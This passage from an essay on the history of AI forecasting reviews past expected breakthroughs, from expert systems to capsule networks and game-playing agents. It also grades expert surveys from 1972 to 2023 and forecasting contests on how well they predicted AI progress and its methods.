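Specialists who knew the project well were kinder. Tick (1992), who had worked at ICOT, wrote in *ICOT Evaluation Report* that most foreign researchers considered the vision a great success and the lack of competitive hardware the main failure. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised the enormous gains from parallel processing. ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* supports this, reporting that programs ran dozens to hundreds of times faster than on a single processor. But these were gains in speed, which does not correct the errors an expert system makes when it lacks a rule.

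The American response was larger than the Japanese project. DARPA committed $1 billion over ten years to a Strategic Computing Program, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). It was to produce an assistant for fighter pilots, a self-driving army vehicle and a system for managing naval air battles. Federal spending on AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988. Contractors then struggled to meet the program's milestones, and cheaper general-purpose workstations destroyed the market for the special computers on which many expert systems ran. A small change in knowledge or working practice could also make an expert system obsolete. If DEC redesigned a cabinet, for example, somebody had to find and rewrite every rule that mentioned it.

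Some AI researchers voiced doubts publicly before the market fell. At a 1984 panel, Drew McDermott warned of an "AI Winter" if expectations ran too high. That year, Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank, both prominent in the field, argued in Fortune that the systems mostly used 20-year-old techniques that cheaper computers had made practical.

Muehlhauser concludes that most of the excitement was about narrow commercial tools rather than human-level AI. By that more modest standard, expert systems partly succeeded. The National Research Council cites an estimate of more than 12,000 in use in 1997, and the Stanford University News Service reported in 1994 that one had helped the Japanese company Sekisui save about $8 million a year. Feigenbaum and McCorduck were wrong that knowledge engineering would dominate computing. ICOT's interest in parallel hardware looks better in hindsight, although the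 parallel chips that transformed AI multiply numbers rather than draw logical inferences.

### Neural networks in the late 1980s

Some researchers hoped that neural networks could solve the problems that expert systems had failed to solve. After backpropagation was published in 1986, about 2,000 people attended a meeting on neural networks in San Diego, and Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* counted more than 100 companies working on them. DARPA, which had largely abandoned the subject in the 1960s, commissioned a five-month review. In the foreword to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989), Jasper Lupo, the DARPA official responsible, gave his personal view that neural networks would be "the next major advance in computing technology".

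The review itself was more careful. The physicist Richard Feynman had asked the reviewers what neural networks were good for, how they knew this, and how well other techniques did the same job. Their answers were mixed. They examined 77 applications and found four in regular use: a program that assessed loan applicants, a monitor for a light-bulb production line, a speech recogniser with a vocabulary of 100 words, and a device that stabilised voice signals on long-distance telephone lines. The telephone device, which had only one neuron, was the greatest commercial success. A network that classified vowels spoken by 67 people made as many errors as the best conventional method. Another network distinguished a metal cylinder from a rock by sonar 90% of the time, about as well as people and existing programs.

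The reviewers measured speed in connections between neurons processed per second. They estimated typical machines at about 10⁷, a fly at 10⁹ and a human at 10¹⁶. They predicted that new chips would reach about 10¹² within five or six years and that hardware would not be a major bottleneck if DARPA funded a balanced programme.

AlexNet shows how much depended on that prediction. Processing one image took AlexNet roughly 0.7 billion multiplications, and training on it took about three times as many, so 90 passes through 1.2 million images required about 2.3 × 10¹⁷. At 10⁷ multiplications a second, training would have lasted about 700 years, and at 10¹² a second, less than three days. Krizhevsky's two graphics cards managed about half the higher speed in 2012. By this rough measure, the computing power that the reviewers expected by about 1994 reached an ordinary research group some eighteen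 years late. The reviewers did recognise that researchers knew little about how training time would grow with larger problems.

DARPA offered neural network research less money than enthusiasts wanted. The Scientist's *Neural Nets Are Sparking Heated Debates Among Their Enthusiasts* reported that the review had suggested spending more than $400 million over eight years. DARPA instead announced $33 million for 17 months, after which it would decide whether to continue (Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988)). It planned to spend much of the money on comparing neural networks with a rival statistical method for speed, accuracy and cost, according to The Scientist's *Funding Briefs*.

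Alspector and Dietterich (2020), in *DARPA's Role in Machine Learning*, write that the programme ran for eight years and that neural networks showed "clear superiority" in recognising speech, military targets and sonar signals. Joshua Alspector sat on one of the 1988 panels and designed neural-network chips, so he may overstate their success. Researchers still lost interest, and support vector machines and other statistical methods dominated the 1990s. Alspector and Dietterich attribute the decline largely to a lack of computing power, which at the time limited researchers to training two layers of weights. Neural networks for driving had a similar problem. According to Defense Media Network, leaves and muddy tyre tracks easily confused DARPA-funded vehicles of the 1980s because their computers were too weak.

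Lupo's forecast was wrong about 1998 but accurately described 2018. A company that invested because of it would probably have failed long before AlexNet, but a student who took it seriously in 1988 could have been a leader of the field at fifty.

### Compressed sensing

Compressed sensing is a mathematical method for reconstructing a signal from surprisingly few measurements. It works when the signal is sparse, meaning that most of its entries are zero or become zero when the signal is written in the right form. Suppose only one number in a list of four isn't zero. One measurement adds up all four numbers and gives 5. Another multiplies them by 1, 2, 3 and 4 in turn, adds the results, and gives 15. Since 15 / 5 = 3, the third number must be 5, so two measurements are enough to recover all four numbers.

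Practical versions use random weights and allow many non-zero entries. If k of a signal's n entries matter, the number of measurements needed is roughly k × ln(n/k) times a small constant. For an image with a million entries of which 10,000 matter, k × ln(n/k) is about 46,000.

Emmanuel Candès, Terence Tao and David Donoho developed the theory of compressed sensing in the mid-2000s. Soon afterwards, a guest writer on the blog behind *Deep Learning 2012* called it a revolution in signal processing and asked how it would change machine learning. There were reasons to expect a large effect. Random measurements could shrink data while preserving the distances between examples, and the number of measurements needed depended on the complexity of the data rather than the number of examples. A respected model of human vision also used random projections.

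The same post warned that machine-learning researchers had already tried random projections for tasks such as recognising faces, and found them only about as good as an older method of shrinking data. The theory also assumed that the user already knew a form in which the signal was sparse. For photographs of cats and dogs, finding a useful form is most of the problem, and deep networks succeeded by learning one from examples.

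Compressed sensing later succeeded in other fields, most visibly in medicine, where it shortens MRI scans by letting the scanner take fewer measurements. It is a mild example of a false alarm in machine learning, because the post was phrased as a question and included no date or probability. But a reader at the time who judged ideas by the quality of their mathematics would have had good reason to choose it over neural networks.

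### Capsule networks

In October 2017 Geoffrey Hinton, with Sara Sabour and Nicholas Frosst at Google, published a new design meant to fix a weakness in networks like AlexNet. These networks use pooling, which keeps the strongest response in a small area and discards its exact position, so a network may detect two eyes, a nose and a mouth but not whether they are arranged as a face. Hinton had long considered pooling a mistake.

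A capsule is a group of neurons whose output is a vector. The vector's length represents the probability that a part is present, and its direction represents properties such as position and angle. Each capsule uses learned weights to predict the vector of the larger object it might belong to. If the nose capsule and the mouth capsule both predict an upright face in the same place, the network strengthens their links to the face capsule. If the mouth is above the nose, the predictions disagree and the links weaken. The network repeats this adjustment, called routing by agreement, a few times for every image.

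The early results were good on simple images. On MNIST the error was 0.25%, and on pairs of overlapping digits it was 5.2%, compared with 8.1% for an ordinary convolutional network. But on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, seven capsule networks combined had an error of 10.6%, while the best conventional networks had an error of about 3%. Sabour and her co-authors acknowledged that capsules probably needed many more small insights before they could beat a well-developed technology. Press coverage was less cautious, partly because Hinton had been right about neural networks when most of his colleagues were wrong.

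In 2019 Inyoung Paik and colleagues compared five routing methods and found that they often did worse than setting the links uniformly or at random. Routing by agreement now seems more likely to have been the wrong solution to a real problem, because capsules have gone nine years without a convincing result on large images. They may still have been a good idea that nobody could test properly, as neural networks were in 1988. Paul Barham and Michael Isard of Google argued in 2019 that existing chips and software ran capsules inefficiently, which discouraged anyone from testing them at scale. Vision researchers moved to transformers instead.

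### Game-playing agents

From about 2015 to 2019, many researchers expected reinforcement learning in games to be the main way to reach general AI. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for a reported £400 million. A year later DeepMind published a program that learned 49 Atari games from the screen and the score alone, and reached at least three-quarters of a human tester's score on 29 of them. Its Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. That December, OpenAI released Universe, a collection of more than a thousand games and other computer tasks. OpenAI hoped that an agent trained on many of them would learn new ones quickly.

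The reasoning was plausible because games supply endless practice and an objective score, and one learning method worked on many of them. After each success, a harder game was the natural next step. As late as 2020, Alspector and Dietterich wrote that the method behind the Atari program could train cars and drones.

There was also evidence against this expectation at the time. Researchers at the company Vicarious reported in 2017 that an agent trained on the Atari game Breakout played badly after they moved its paddle slightly up the screen. In April 2019 OpenAI's program beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2, but it had practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years and could play with only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters. Yann LeCun had told a conference in 2016 that if intelligence were a cake, reinforcement learning would be only the cherry on top, and most of the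 cake would be learning without labels or rewards.

OpenAI had released GPT-2 two months before the Dota match. GPT-2 turned out to be the better indication of how machine learning would develop over the next few years, though the match was by far the more impressive performance.

Reinforcement learning then came back. The Atari experiments of Christiano and colleagues led to RLHF, and in 2024 OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1. Both uses started from a language model that already had broad general knowledge. People who had expected progress to come mainly from games looked wrong in 2020. By 2026 they looked right about the importance of reinforcement learning, but still wrong about where models would get their general knowledge. Similarly, the hope that unlabelled data would be the key to vision looked wrong when AlexNet succeeded with labelled images, but training on unlabelled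 data later worked for language models.

### Whether anyone could have told the difference

It seems reasonable to separate real shifts from false alarms by checking whether a method improves steadily with more computing power, whether independent groups have replicated its results, and whether it does well on tests that sceptics respect.

| Expected shift | Better results with more computing power | Success by independent groups | Success on sceptics' tests |
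|---|---|---|---|
| Expert systems | No; they needed more rules | Yes, in many companies | Partly; customers paid for them |
| Fifth Generation | Faster, but not shown to be more capable | Little | No |
| Neural networks, 1988 | Too little power to find out | Yes | Mostly ties with older methods |
| Compressed sensing | Not shown for machine learning | Yes, in signal processing | Not in machine learning |
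| Capsule networks | Not shown on large images | Mixed | No |
| Game-playing agents | Yes | Yes | Yes, but only in games |

Deep learning had all three by late 2012. Four groups had replicated the speech results, AlexNet had won on real photographs, and its makers reported that larger networks did better. *Deep Learning 2012* called this "a significant capability breakout" and a rare event in research. It cited the gains in speech and vision, a win in an open data-science contest, and strong industry support. None of the first five cases in the table had comparable evidence for the shift people expected.

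These tests have two serious weaknesses. Neural networks would have failed them in 2010, when even LeCun's could at best match hand-designed features, so the tests would have given investors and researchers little lead time. And game-playing agents passed all three tests but did not become the main approach to general AI.

The agents mostly could not use what they had learned in one game to play another. But researchers quickly adapted AlexNet to finding objects within a scene, the transformer parsed sentences well with little adjustment, and GPT-1 showed some skill at tasks before anyone trained it on them. How easily a success carries over to a second task may be a better sign of a major shift than how impressive the success is. Expert systems spread from medicine to computer orders, but programmers had to write new rules each time. This test is partly a product of hindsight, because it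 comes from comparing cases whose outcomes are already known.

Nobody has a complete list of the shifts that experts have expected since the 1980s, and these six cases are hand-picked from the famous ones, so they can't show what share of promising signals are false alarms. Even a deliberate search can produce a lopsided sample. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts in a collection of 65 about human-level AI came from the earliest AI scientists, a close group of 1990s futurists and one blogger's series of interviews. Failed expectations about particular methods are probably harder to collect, because people seldom write histories of ideas that their colleagues quietly dropped.

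## What surveys and forecasting tournaments got right and wrong

In 2016, machine-learning researchers estimated fairly well how many of 32 tasks AI would master over the next few years. In 2022, a similar group gave future dates for several tasks that AI had already done. Neither group said which methods would bring the progress, mostly because the surveys didn't include that question.

### Early polls, 1972 to 2013

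In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show intelligence at an adult human level. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* gives the median answer as 50 years, or 2022. Voters at AI@50, a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, were much more doubtful. Of these, 41% said machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would. Many of the voters were probably students, according to a comment by Muehlhauser in AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey*.

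Four more polls followed within a few years. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reported the views of 21 people at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) collected 35 responses at a conference in Oxford. Alexander Kruel interviewed 37 experts, of whom 20 gave a full set of dates, according to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) received 170 responses in 2012 and 2013 from people at two conferences, members of a Greek professional association and authors on a list of the 100 most cited in AI.

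| Poll | Answers | Median date for an even chance of human-level AI | What it covered about methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | 67 | 2022 | How much brain studies would contribute |
| AI@50, 2006 | 123 | After 2056 | When people would understand the brain well enough to simulate thought |
| AGI conference, 2009 | 21 | 2040, for passing as human in conversation | A choice of eight designs |
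| Oxford, 2011 | 35 | 2050 | How closely the first system would resemble a brain |
| Kruel, 2011–12 | 37 | 2035 | None in AI Impacts' summary |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 2040 | A list of 17 answers |

A few of these polls asked which approach would succeed, and neural networks did not come first in any of them. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* lists the eight designs in the 2009 poll, which included neural networks, probability theory, evolutionary learning and a large hand-written store of knowledge. Most respondents wanted to combine several approaches. Among the single approaches, probability theory had the most supporters, but Goertzel and colleagues found that none had strong support from more than a few people. In the Oxford poll, 8 people expected a very close copy of the brain, 12 a design inspired by it and 12 something completely artificial. Sandberg and Bostrom could not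 distinguish this from an even split.

Müller and Bostrom's poll is the most interesting because they sent the first invitations in November 2012, a month after Krizhevsky presented AlexNet in Florence. Respondents could choose as many approaches as they liked. Cognitive science was the most popular at 47.9%, followed by integrated cognitive architectures (designs that combine several mental abilities in one system) and algorithms taken from neuroscience, at 42.0% each. Neural networks got 39.6%, faster hardware 37.3% and large datasets 35.5%.

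AlexNet had just combined neural networks, large datasets and faster hardware. Many survey respondents thought each of these would help, but more expected the study of the mind to help, as CIFAR's founding proposal had. Another option, "other method(s) currently completely unknown", was chosen by 32.5%.

These percentages support only limited conclusions. Müller and Bostrom included the question partly to make people think about what human-level AI would involve before they gave a date, and wrote that the specific options did not matter much. One respondent complained, in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, that the list should have had a box for machine learning as a whole. The approaches people chose also had no relevant correlation with the dates they gave, which is odd if they based those dates on how they expected the work to proceed.

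Sandberg and Bostrom also asked respondents whether IBM's Watson program would beat two human champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in a match only a month away. The median respondent correctly favored Watson, giving it a 64.5% chance of winning. By then, though, Watson had already played a training match, and one respondent thought it had already won the real one.

### The 2016 survey and its grades

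Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues ran a much larger survey in May and June 2016, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). They invited everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 people (21%) replied. Each researcher estimated when AI would be able to do a few tasks drawn at random from a list of 32.

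The tasks were much more specific than "human-level AI". AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) lists them, including folding laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing-store employee and writing simple Python code, such as a program that sorts a list. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to.

Levermore (2023), who worked at the research group Rethink Priorities, graded the answers in February 2023. He took the years by which the median researcher saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI doing each task, and checked which tasks AI had publicly managed. He estimated that the researchers had expected about nine successes by then, and he counted ten. Their Brier score was 0.21, better than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% every time. The score would have been worse if every date had been 1.5 times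 as far away (about 0.27) or 1.5 times closer (0.29).

Those figures support Levermore's view that the researchers judged the overall pace well. They were worse at predicting which tasks would come first. If they had given all 32 tasks the same probability, 28%, which also adds up to nine successes, they would have scored 0.22, almost exactly their actual score. They therefore gained hardly anything overall from giving different tasks different dates. Their ranking of the tasks still had some value, because the score worsened to 0.31 when Levermore shuffled the forecasts among the tasks at random, though a typical shuffle would score about 0.27.

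Alexander graded the same forecasts a few months later in *Through a Glass Darkly* and was even more impressed. He counted six tasks that AI had mastered before the median date, six that were late or overdue, and two that were on time (poker in 2019 and high-school history essays in 2023). Only one result fell outside the researchers' 90% range. They had been 90% sure that AI would beat the best Angry Birds players by then, and it had not.

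*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) was stricter, counting only two successes by January 2022: poker and a DeepMind program that beat the human benchmark on Atari games. The 2016 forecasts implied about four by then, with a plausible range of one to seven. Neither Levermore nor Alexander accepted the Atari result, and they disagreed with each other about the essays. Poker is the only success that appears in all three counts.

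Some of this is due to different grading dates, but much of it comes from the questions. A grader has to decide what counts as a typical human, and whether a laboratory could have done something it never tried. Levermore thought any count from 7 to 15 successes would be defensible. The researchers would look too cautious at 15 and a little too optimistic at 7, so "about right" describes the middle of a fairly wide range.

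### The 2022 repeat

Grace's team repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same questions and about 740 researchers, 45 of whom had also taken part in 2016. This time, by Alexander's count, AI achieved nine tasks earlier than the median forecast and none on time or late. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance each of happening by then.

AI had already done several of these tasks when the researchers answered. The program Pluribus had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the median forecast in 2022 for that task was 2027. Sorting pictures of unfamiliar objects into groups and writing simple Python had both been possible since 2021, and the researchers expected each in 2025.

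Perhaps people assumed nobody would ask about a task AI had already mastered, so they decided they had misunderstood the question. Alexander checked this with tasks that AI had not yet mastered at the time of the survey. ChatGPT came out about three months later, and his judges ruled that it could do five of them. The researchers had expected those five to take between four and ten years.

Researchers also poorly predicted the order in which AI would master tasks. The correlation between the predicted and actual orders was only 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. They expected AI to win at Angry Birds before it mastered any other task, but it had still not done so by June 2023.

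Alexander's explanation is that both groups answered in much the same way. Someone with no detailed view of a problem may choose a delay that sounds right for its difficulty. People say "six years" when a task seems hard but not hopeless, and that answer sounds as reasonable in 2022 as in 2016. If AI first manages the task in 2023, the person who said "six years" in 2016 looks very perceptive and the one who said it in 2022 looks foolish, although they used the same rule.

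The survey allows a rough test. If researchers had a fixed date in mind, they should have given the same date in 2016 and 2022, unless they learned something new. If they had a fixed delay in mind, the date they gave in 2022 should have been six years later. The median date was three years later, halfway between the two.

This explanation of the 2022 failure is persuasive, but it also makes the 2016 success less impressive. In both years researchers placed the moderately hard tasks five to ten years away, and in 2016 that happened to be about right. Habit can't explain everything, though, because the dates for three tasks moved 14 to 29 years closer: writing a bestselling novel, proving publishable theorems and competing with the best students in the Putnam, an American university mathematics contest.

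### How the wording moved the date

The best-known results of these surveys are the dates for human-level AI, which are also the least stable. Grace and her colleagues asked some researchers when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first. In 2016 the answers were 2061 for all tasks and 2138 for all occupations.

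To get a single date, the organisers fitted a smooth curve of probability over time to each researcher's three estimates. They then averaged the curves and found the year when the average reached 50%. Simple medians give shorter delays but the same pattern, with 40 years for all tasks and 90 for all occupations.

Researchers answered the question about all occupations after considering truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers one at a time, which may have led them to think of obstacles that the general question did not bring to mind. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the report on the 2023 survey, says that the cause is unknown. It suggests that some respondents might also have been thinking of when employers would adopt the machines, although they were instructed not to.

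A small change in the wording of the question also affected the forecasts. The organisers asked half of the respondents for the year in which the chance of machines that could do every task would reach 50%, and the other half for the chance by a given year. In 2023 the answers to the first version implied that such machines were 17 years away, and the answers to the second implied 34 years. The choice of respondents matters too. In 2016 people who had taken their first degree in Asia expected such machines in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected them in 74 years.

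| Survey | Researchers | Even chance of AI doing all tasks | Even chance of AI doing all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2019 | 296 | 2060, under an easier definition | — |
| 2022 | About 740 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

Zhang and colleagues ran the 2019 survey and defined human-level AI as machines that beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. They also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016, and for the 49 whose answers they could match, the forecast date for human-level AI under the old definition moved from 2062 to 2076. With so few people, this could easily be chance. But most of the forecasts for specific tasks had moved closer since 2016, and they found no significant correlation between a researcher's dates for tasks and their date for human-level AI. Researchers do not seem to have based their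 forecasts for human-level AI on their forecasts for specific tasks.

The 2023 survey shows the same gap. After a year that included ChatGPT and GPT-4, the forecast date for AI to do all tasks moved 13 years closer, while the dates for the 32 specific tasks moved only one year closer on average. The larger shift probably reflects a general feeling that AI was speeding up more than it reflects new views about particular tasks.

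The 2023 forecasts for mathematics underestimated how fast AI would progress. Researchers expected AI to take 27 years to solve long-standing open problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Three years later, AI had solved several long-standing open problems.

### Forecasting contests

Experienced forecasters also underestimated progress in AI, so researchers' errors may not be due only to a lack of training in forecasting. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, organised a contest in which experienced forecasters predicted scores on AI benchmarks. For June 2022 they expected a best score of about 13% on MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, but the result was about 50%. On MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, they expected about 57%, and the result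 was about 68%.

These were forecasts of exact numbers only about a year ahead, so vague questions can't explain the misses. A change of method explains much of the larger miss, on MATH. Google's Minerva achieved that score by writing out its reasoning and choosing the most common of many answers. Wei and colleagues published their results on written reasoning steps only after the contest had opened, so a forecaster extrapolating from earlier scores in 2021 could not have included them.

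In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament compared the forecasts of specialists with those of superforecasters, people who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts but are mostly not specialists in the subject. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave it 8.6%. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard.

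On that question alone, the experts' Brier score would be 0.84 and the superforecasters' 0.95. Both are far worse than a 50% forecast would have scored. The experts came closer, but one surprising event is weak evidence for ranking two groups, for the reasons Denrell and Fang gave. The comparison suggests that general forecasting skill did not protect against this error.

The forecasting website Metaculus has a longer record. Its users predict thousands of events, and the site gives more weight to people who have been right before. Alexander cites an analysis by Vasco Grilo of 1,373 yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts easily beat a simple formula based on how often similar things had happened, but by less on AI questions (0.88 points) than on questions in general (1.25 points). This could mean that AI is harder to forecast, or only that Metaculus users chose harder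 questions about it.

Their forecasts for general AI changed a lot. On one popular question, the predicted date started at 2055, fell to 2033 after GPT-3, and then rose again. It dropped sharply in April 2022, when Google published PaLM, a larger language model that used much the same method as GPT-3. It then barely changed after ChatGPT and GPT-4.

Some users defended the drop by saying that PaLM had removed a doubt by confirming the scaling laws. Alexander replied that it had only confirmed what most of them already believed. Kokotajlo suggested another reason, that a dramatic result prompts people to think the question through again. If so, the date of a change in the forecast may depend more on when people were paying attention than on when the evidence arrived.

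Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy tried to avoid such swings with an explicit model. In 2020 she estimated how much computing power it would take to train a system comparable to a human brain, and when someone would be willing to pay for it. Her median estimate was 2052. Two years later she moved it to 2040, partly because GPT models had impressed her more than she expected and partly because she corrected some of her inputs. An advantage of her approach is that critics can dispute each assumption separately. It also largely avoids the question of which methods would be used, because it treats computing power as the main constraint.

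### Right about the task, silent about the method

By Alexander's grading, the 2016 researchers correctly predicted the year when AI would be able to write high-school essays. The transformer did not exist at the time, and nobody had trained a large language model of the modern kind. A safety researcher who trusted the forecast would have known when to expect machine-written essays, but not whether to spend the years until then studying language models, game-playing agents or programs with hand-written rules.

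Forecasters can predict when AI will be able to do a task without knowing how, by extending past trends. Grace and colleagues pointed out in their 2016 survey that individual breakthroughs are unpredictable but that progress in many technologies has been remarkably regular over long periods. Forecasters can also identify a promising approach without predicting when it will produce results. In 2023 Noam Brown said publicly that the gains could be huge if someone found a general way to use extra computation at inference time, but he gave no date for any particular achievement.

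The order of the tasks in the 2016 forecasts does give a hint about methods. In Levermore's table, the median researcher gave eight tasks at least an even chance within five and a half years. Four of these were games: poker, StarCraft, Angry Birds, and Atari games after 20 minutes of practice. Of the four, Levermore judged that AI had managed only poker. AI also managed six tasks that researchers had thought less likely than not, and five of those involved language or code, such as transcribing speech and answering open-ended questions.

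The researchers answered a few months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, when many people expected game-playing agents to lead the way to general AI. The dates they predicted fit that expectation. But they may simply have thought games were easier than conversation, so the order of the tasks is only weak evidence of what they believed about methods.

Grace's team came closest to asking about methods with a question on the causes of progress. They asked how much less progress the field would have made over the past decade if one input had grown only half as much. In 2016 the median answer was 50% each for cheaper computing and better algorithms, 40% each for data and funding, and 30% for researchers' effort. In 2023 computing still had the largest estimated effect, but algorithms had fallen to the bottom with researchers' effort. Respondents seem to have learned from large language models, but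 the question covered the previous ten years, so it recorded their change of view after the fact.

The 2022 survey of language researchers is an exception, because Michael and colleagues asked directly whether scaling up existing techniques would be enough. A general survey could do something similar by listing the main current approaches, plus "something not on this list", and asking how likely each is to be the leading one in five years. Müller and Bostrom asked a similar question, but it had no date and let respondents select every option.

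### What the surveys are still worth

Alexander considered replacing his whole article with "we don't know" but decided against it. Even the failed 2022 forecasts had a slightly positive correlation with what happened. He also thought that people who hear only that the future is uncertain tend to use this as an excuse for whatever they already believed. Whether they expect AI soon or late, they say nobody can prove them wrong. A published range, even a rough one, makes that excuse harder to use.

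Grace and colleagues make a more modest case in their report on the 2023 survey. They accept that their respondents have no special skill at forecasting, and that the wording effects are a reason not to take any single date literally. But they argue that everyone who plans for AI relies on guesses, and that people who know the technology and have watched it develop are well placed to make them. They recommend combining the surveys with hardware trends, measured capabilities and the views of practised forecasters.

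Changes in forecasts between surveys may be more useful than the forecast dates themselves. Zhang and colleagues hoped that large shifts in opinion might warn of coming breakthroughs. The headline date gave no such warning. It moved by only a year between 2016 and 2022, while the transformer and GPT-3 appeared, and then jumped after ChatGPT.

Forecasts for some specific tasks did better. Between 2016 and 2019, the median date for an AI-written bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034, and the date for doing well in the Putnam contest moved 29 years closer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that new language models based on the transformer may explain the change in the bestseller forecast. Most respondents answered in the autumn of 2019, more than six months before GPT-3 and three years before ChatGPT. Readers could have taken the new bestseller date as a sign that specialists had started to see language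 differently, but the evidence was weak because each task had only about 36 forecasts and the statistical significance depended on the choice of test.

Such changes would be easier to trust if surveys questioned the same people repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute started a panel in 2025 that asks AI specialists for new forecasts at regular intervals. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models mostly drafted and people checked, lists the shortage of forecasts with known outcomes among the field's main weaknesses. It advises governments to use the forecast dates to develop scenarios to prepare for, including early ones, rather than plan around a single year. The record supports that advice, because the researchers' 10% dates and outlying answers have often been closer to what happened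 than their medians.

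## Which signals came early

Most surveys asked little about methods, so the best evidence of early warning comes from grants, technical papers, contest results and individual forecasts. The table lists the clearest signals before each shift. Because researchers accept new methods gradually, each lead time ends at the public result that set off the shift: AlexNet in October 2012, the transformer paper in June 2017, GPT-3 in May 2020, ChatGPT in November 2022 and o1 in September 2024. General acceptance came months or years later.

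| Shift | Signal | Lead time | Who could see it | What it got right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning | CIFAR's grant programme, 2004 | 8 years | Anyone | Direction |
| Deep learning | DARPA's programme, 2009 | 3½ years | Anyone | Direction |
| Deep learning | Cireşan's contest wins, from May 2011 | 17 months | Vision researchers | Direction, mechanism |
| Transformer | Attention network for comparing sentences, 2016 | About a year | Language researchers | Direction and mechanism, on one narrow task |
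| Large-scale training | Baidu's error curves, 2017 | 2½ years | Machine-learning researchers | Direction, mechanism |
| Large-scale training | OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement, 2019 | 15 months | Anyone | Direction, mechanism, consequence |
| Large-scale training | Kaplan's formula, January 2020 | 4 months | Machine-learning researchers | Direction, mechanism, size of the gain |
| Human feedback | Christiano's robot and game experiments, 2017 | 5 years | Machine-learning researchers | Direction, mechanism |
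| Human feedback | Staff bets on ChatGPT's first week, 2022 | Days | OpenAI staff | None; the bets missed the consequence |
| Reasoning models | Kokotajlo's scenario, 2021 | 3 years | Anyone | Direction, date |
| Reasoning models | *STaR*, 2022 | 2½ years | Language researchers | Direction, mechanism |
| Reasoning models | Epoch AI's analysis, July 2023 | 13 months | Anyone | Direction, mechanism, fields that would gain most |
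| Reasoning models | OpenAI's internal results, late 2023 | About 10 months | OpenAI staff | Direction, mechanism |

Only Kokotajlo's scenario included a date that was roughly right. The earliest signals tended to be the least exact. CIFAR and DARPA backed neural networks years ahead for partly mistaken reasons, while Kaplan's formula predicted GPT-3's loss closely but came out only four months before the model. Christiano's experiments are an exception, since they demonstrated a working method five years early. But they used it to teach a simulated robot to do backflips, which gave outsiders little reason to expect a chatbot with millions of users.

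Eleven of the 13 signals were public, though many were meaningful only to specialists. Inside information helped OpenAI's staff anticipate reasoning models but not ChatGPT.

The shifts differ mainly in what people failed to foresee. Before 2012, most vision researchers doubted that neural networks would work on real photographs. Before ChatGPT, specialists knew that the method worked but underestimated how much the public would want it. The transformer came with the least warning, but warning also mattered least there, because translation researchers could test it within months. All 13 signals in the table concern shifts that happened, so the table makes early signals look more reliable than they are.

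### Forecasts from computing power

Computers became much faster before all five shifts, and a few people had built forecasts on that growth decades earlier. Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, compared the computer at his Stanford laboratory with animal nervous systems and found it about a million times too weak. He thought the electronics industry could close the gap in a decade. He argued that AI researchers who looked for clever programs to run on weak computers were repeating the mistake of early aircraft designers, who had struggled with weak engines.

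His adviser, John McCarthy, disagreed in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976). McCarthy thought existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if someone programmed them well, and doubted that the ideas of the time would be enough even with a billion times the power. He suggested that if only power was missing, Moravec could run a program to analyse pictures slowly and show the result. By Moravec's figures, the laboratory's computer should be able to analyse one picture fully in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, and a newer model in about nine hours.

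Judging by AlexNet, each man seems to have been half right. That computer could do roughly a million multiplications a second. At that speed, AlexNet would take about 12 minutes to label a picture, if the machine had room for its 60 million weights, and about 7,000 years to train. A slow computer could therefore have run a good vision program, as McCarthy said, but nobody could have used it to train one on examples.

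In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated how fast a computer would have to be to match the brain. The human retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A computer needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take about a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take about 10¹⁴ instructions a second. Moravec expected home computers to reach that speed before 2030.

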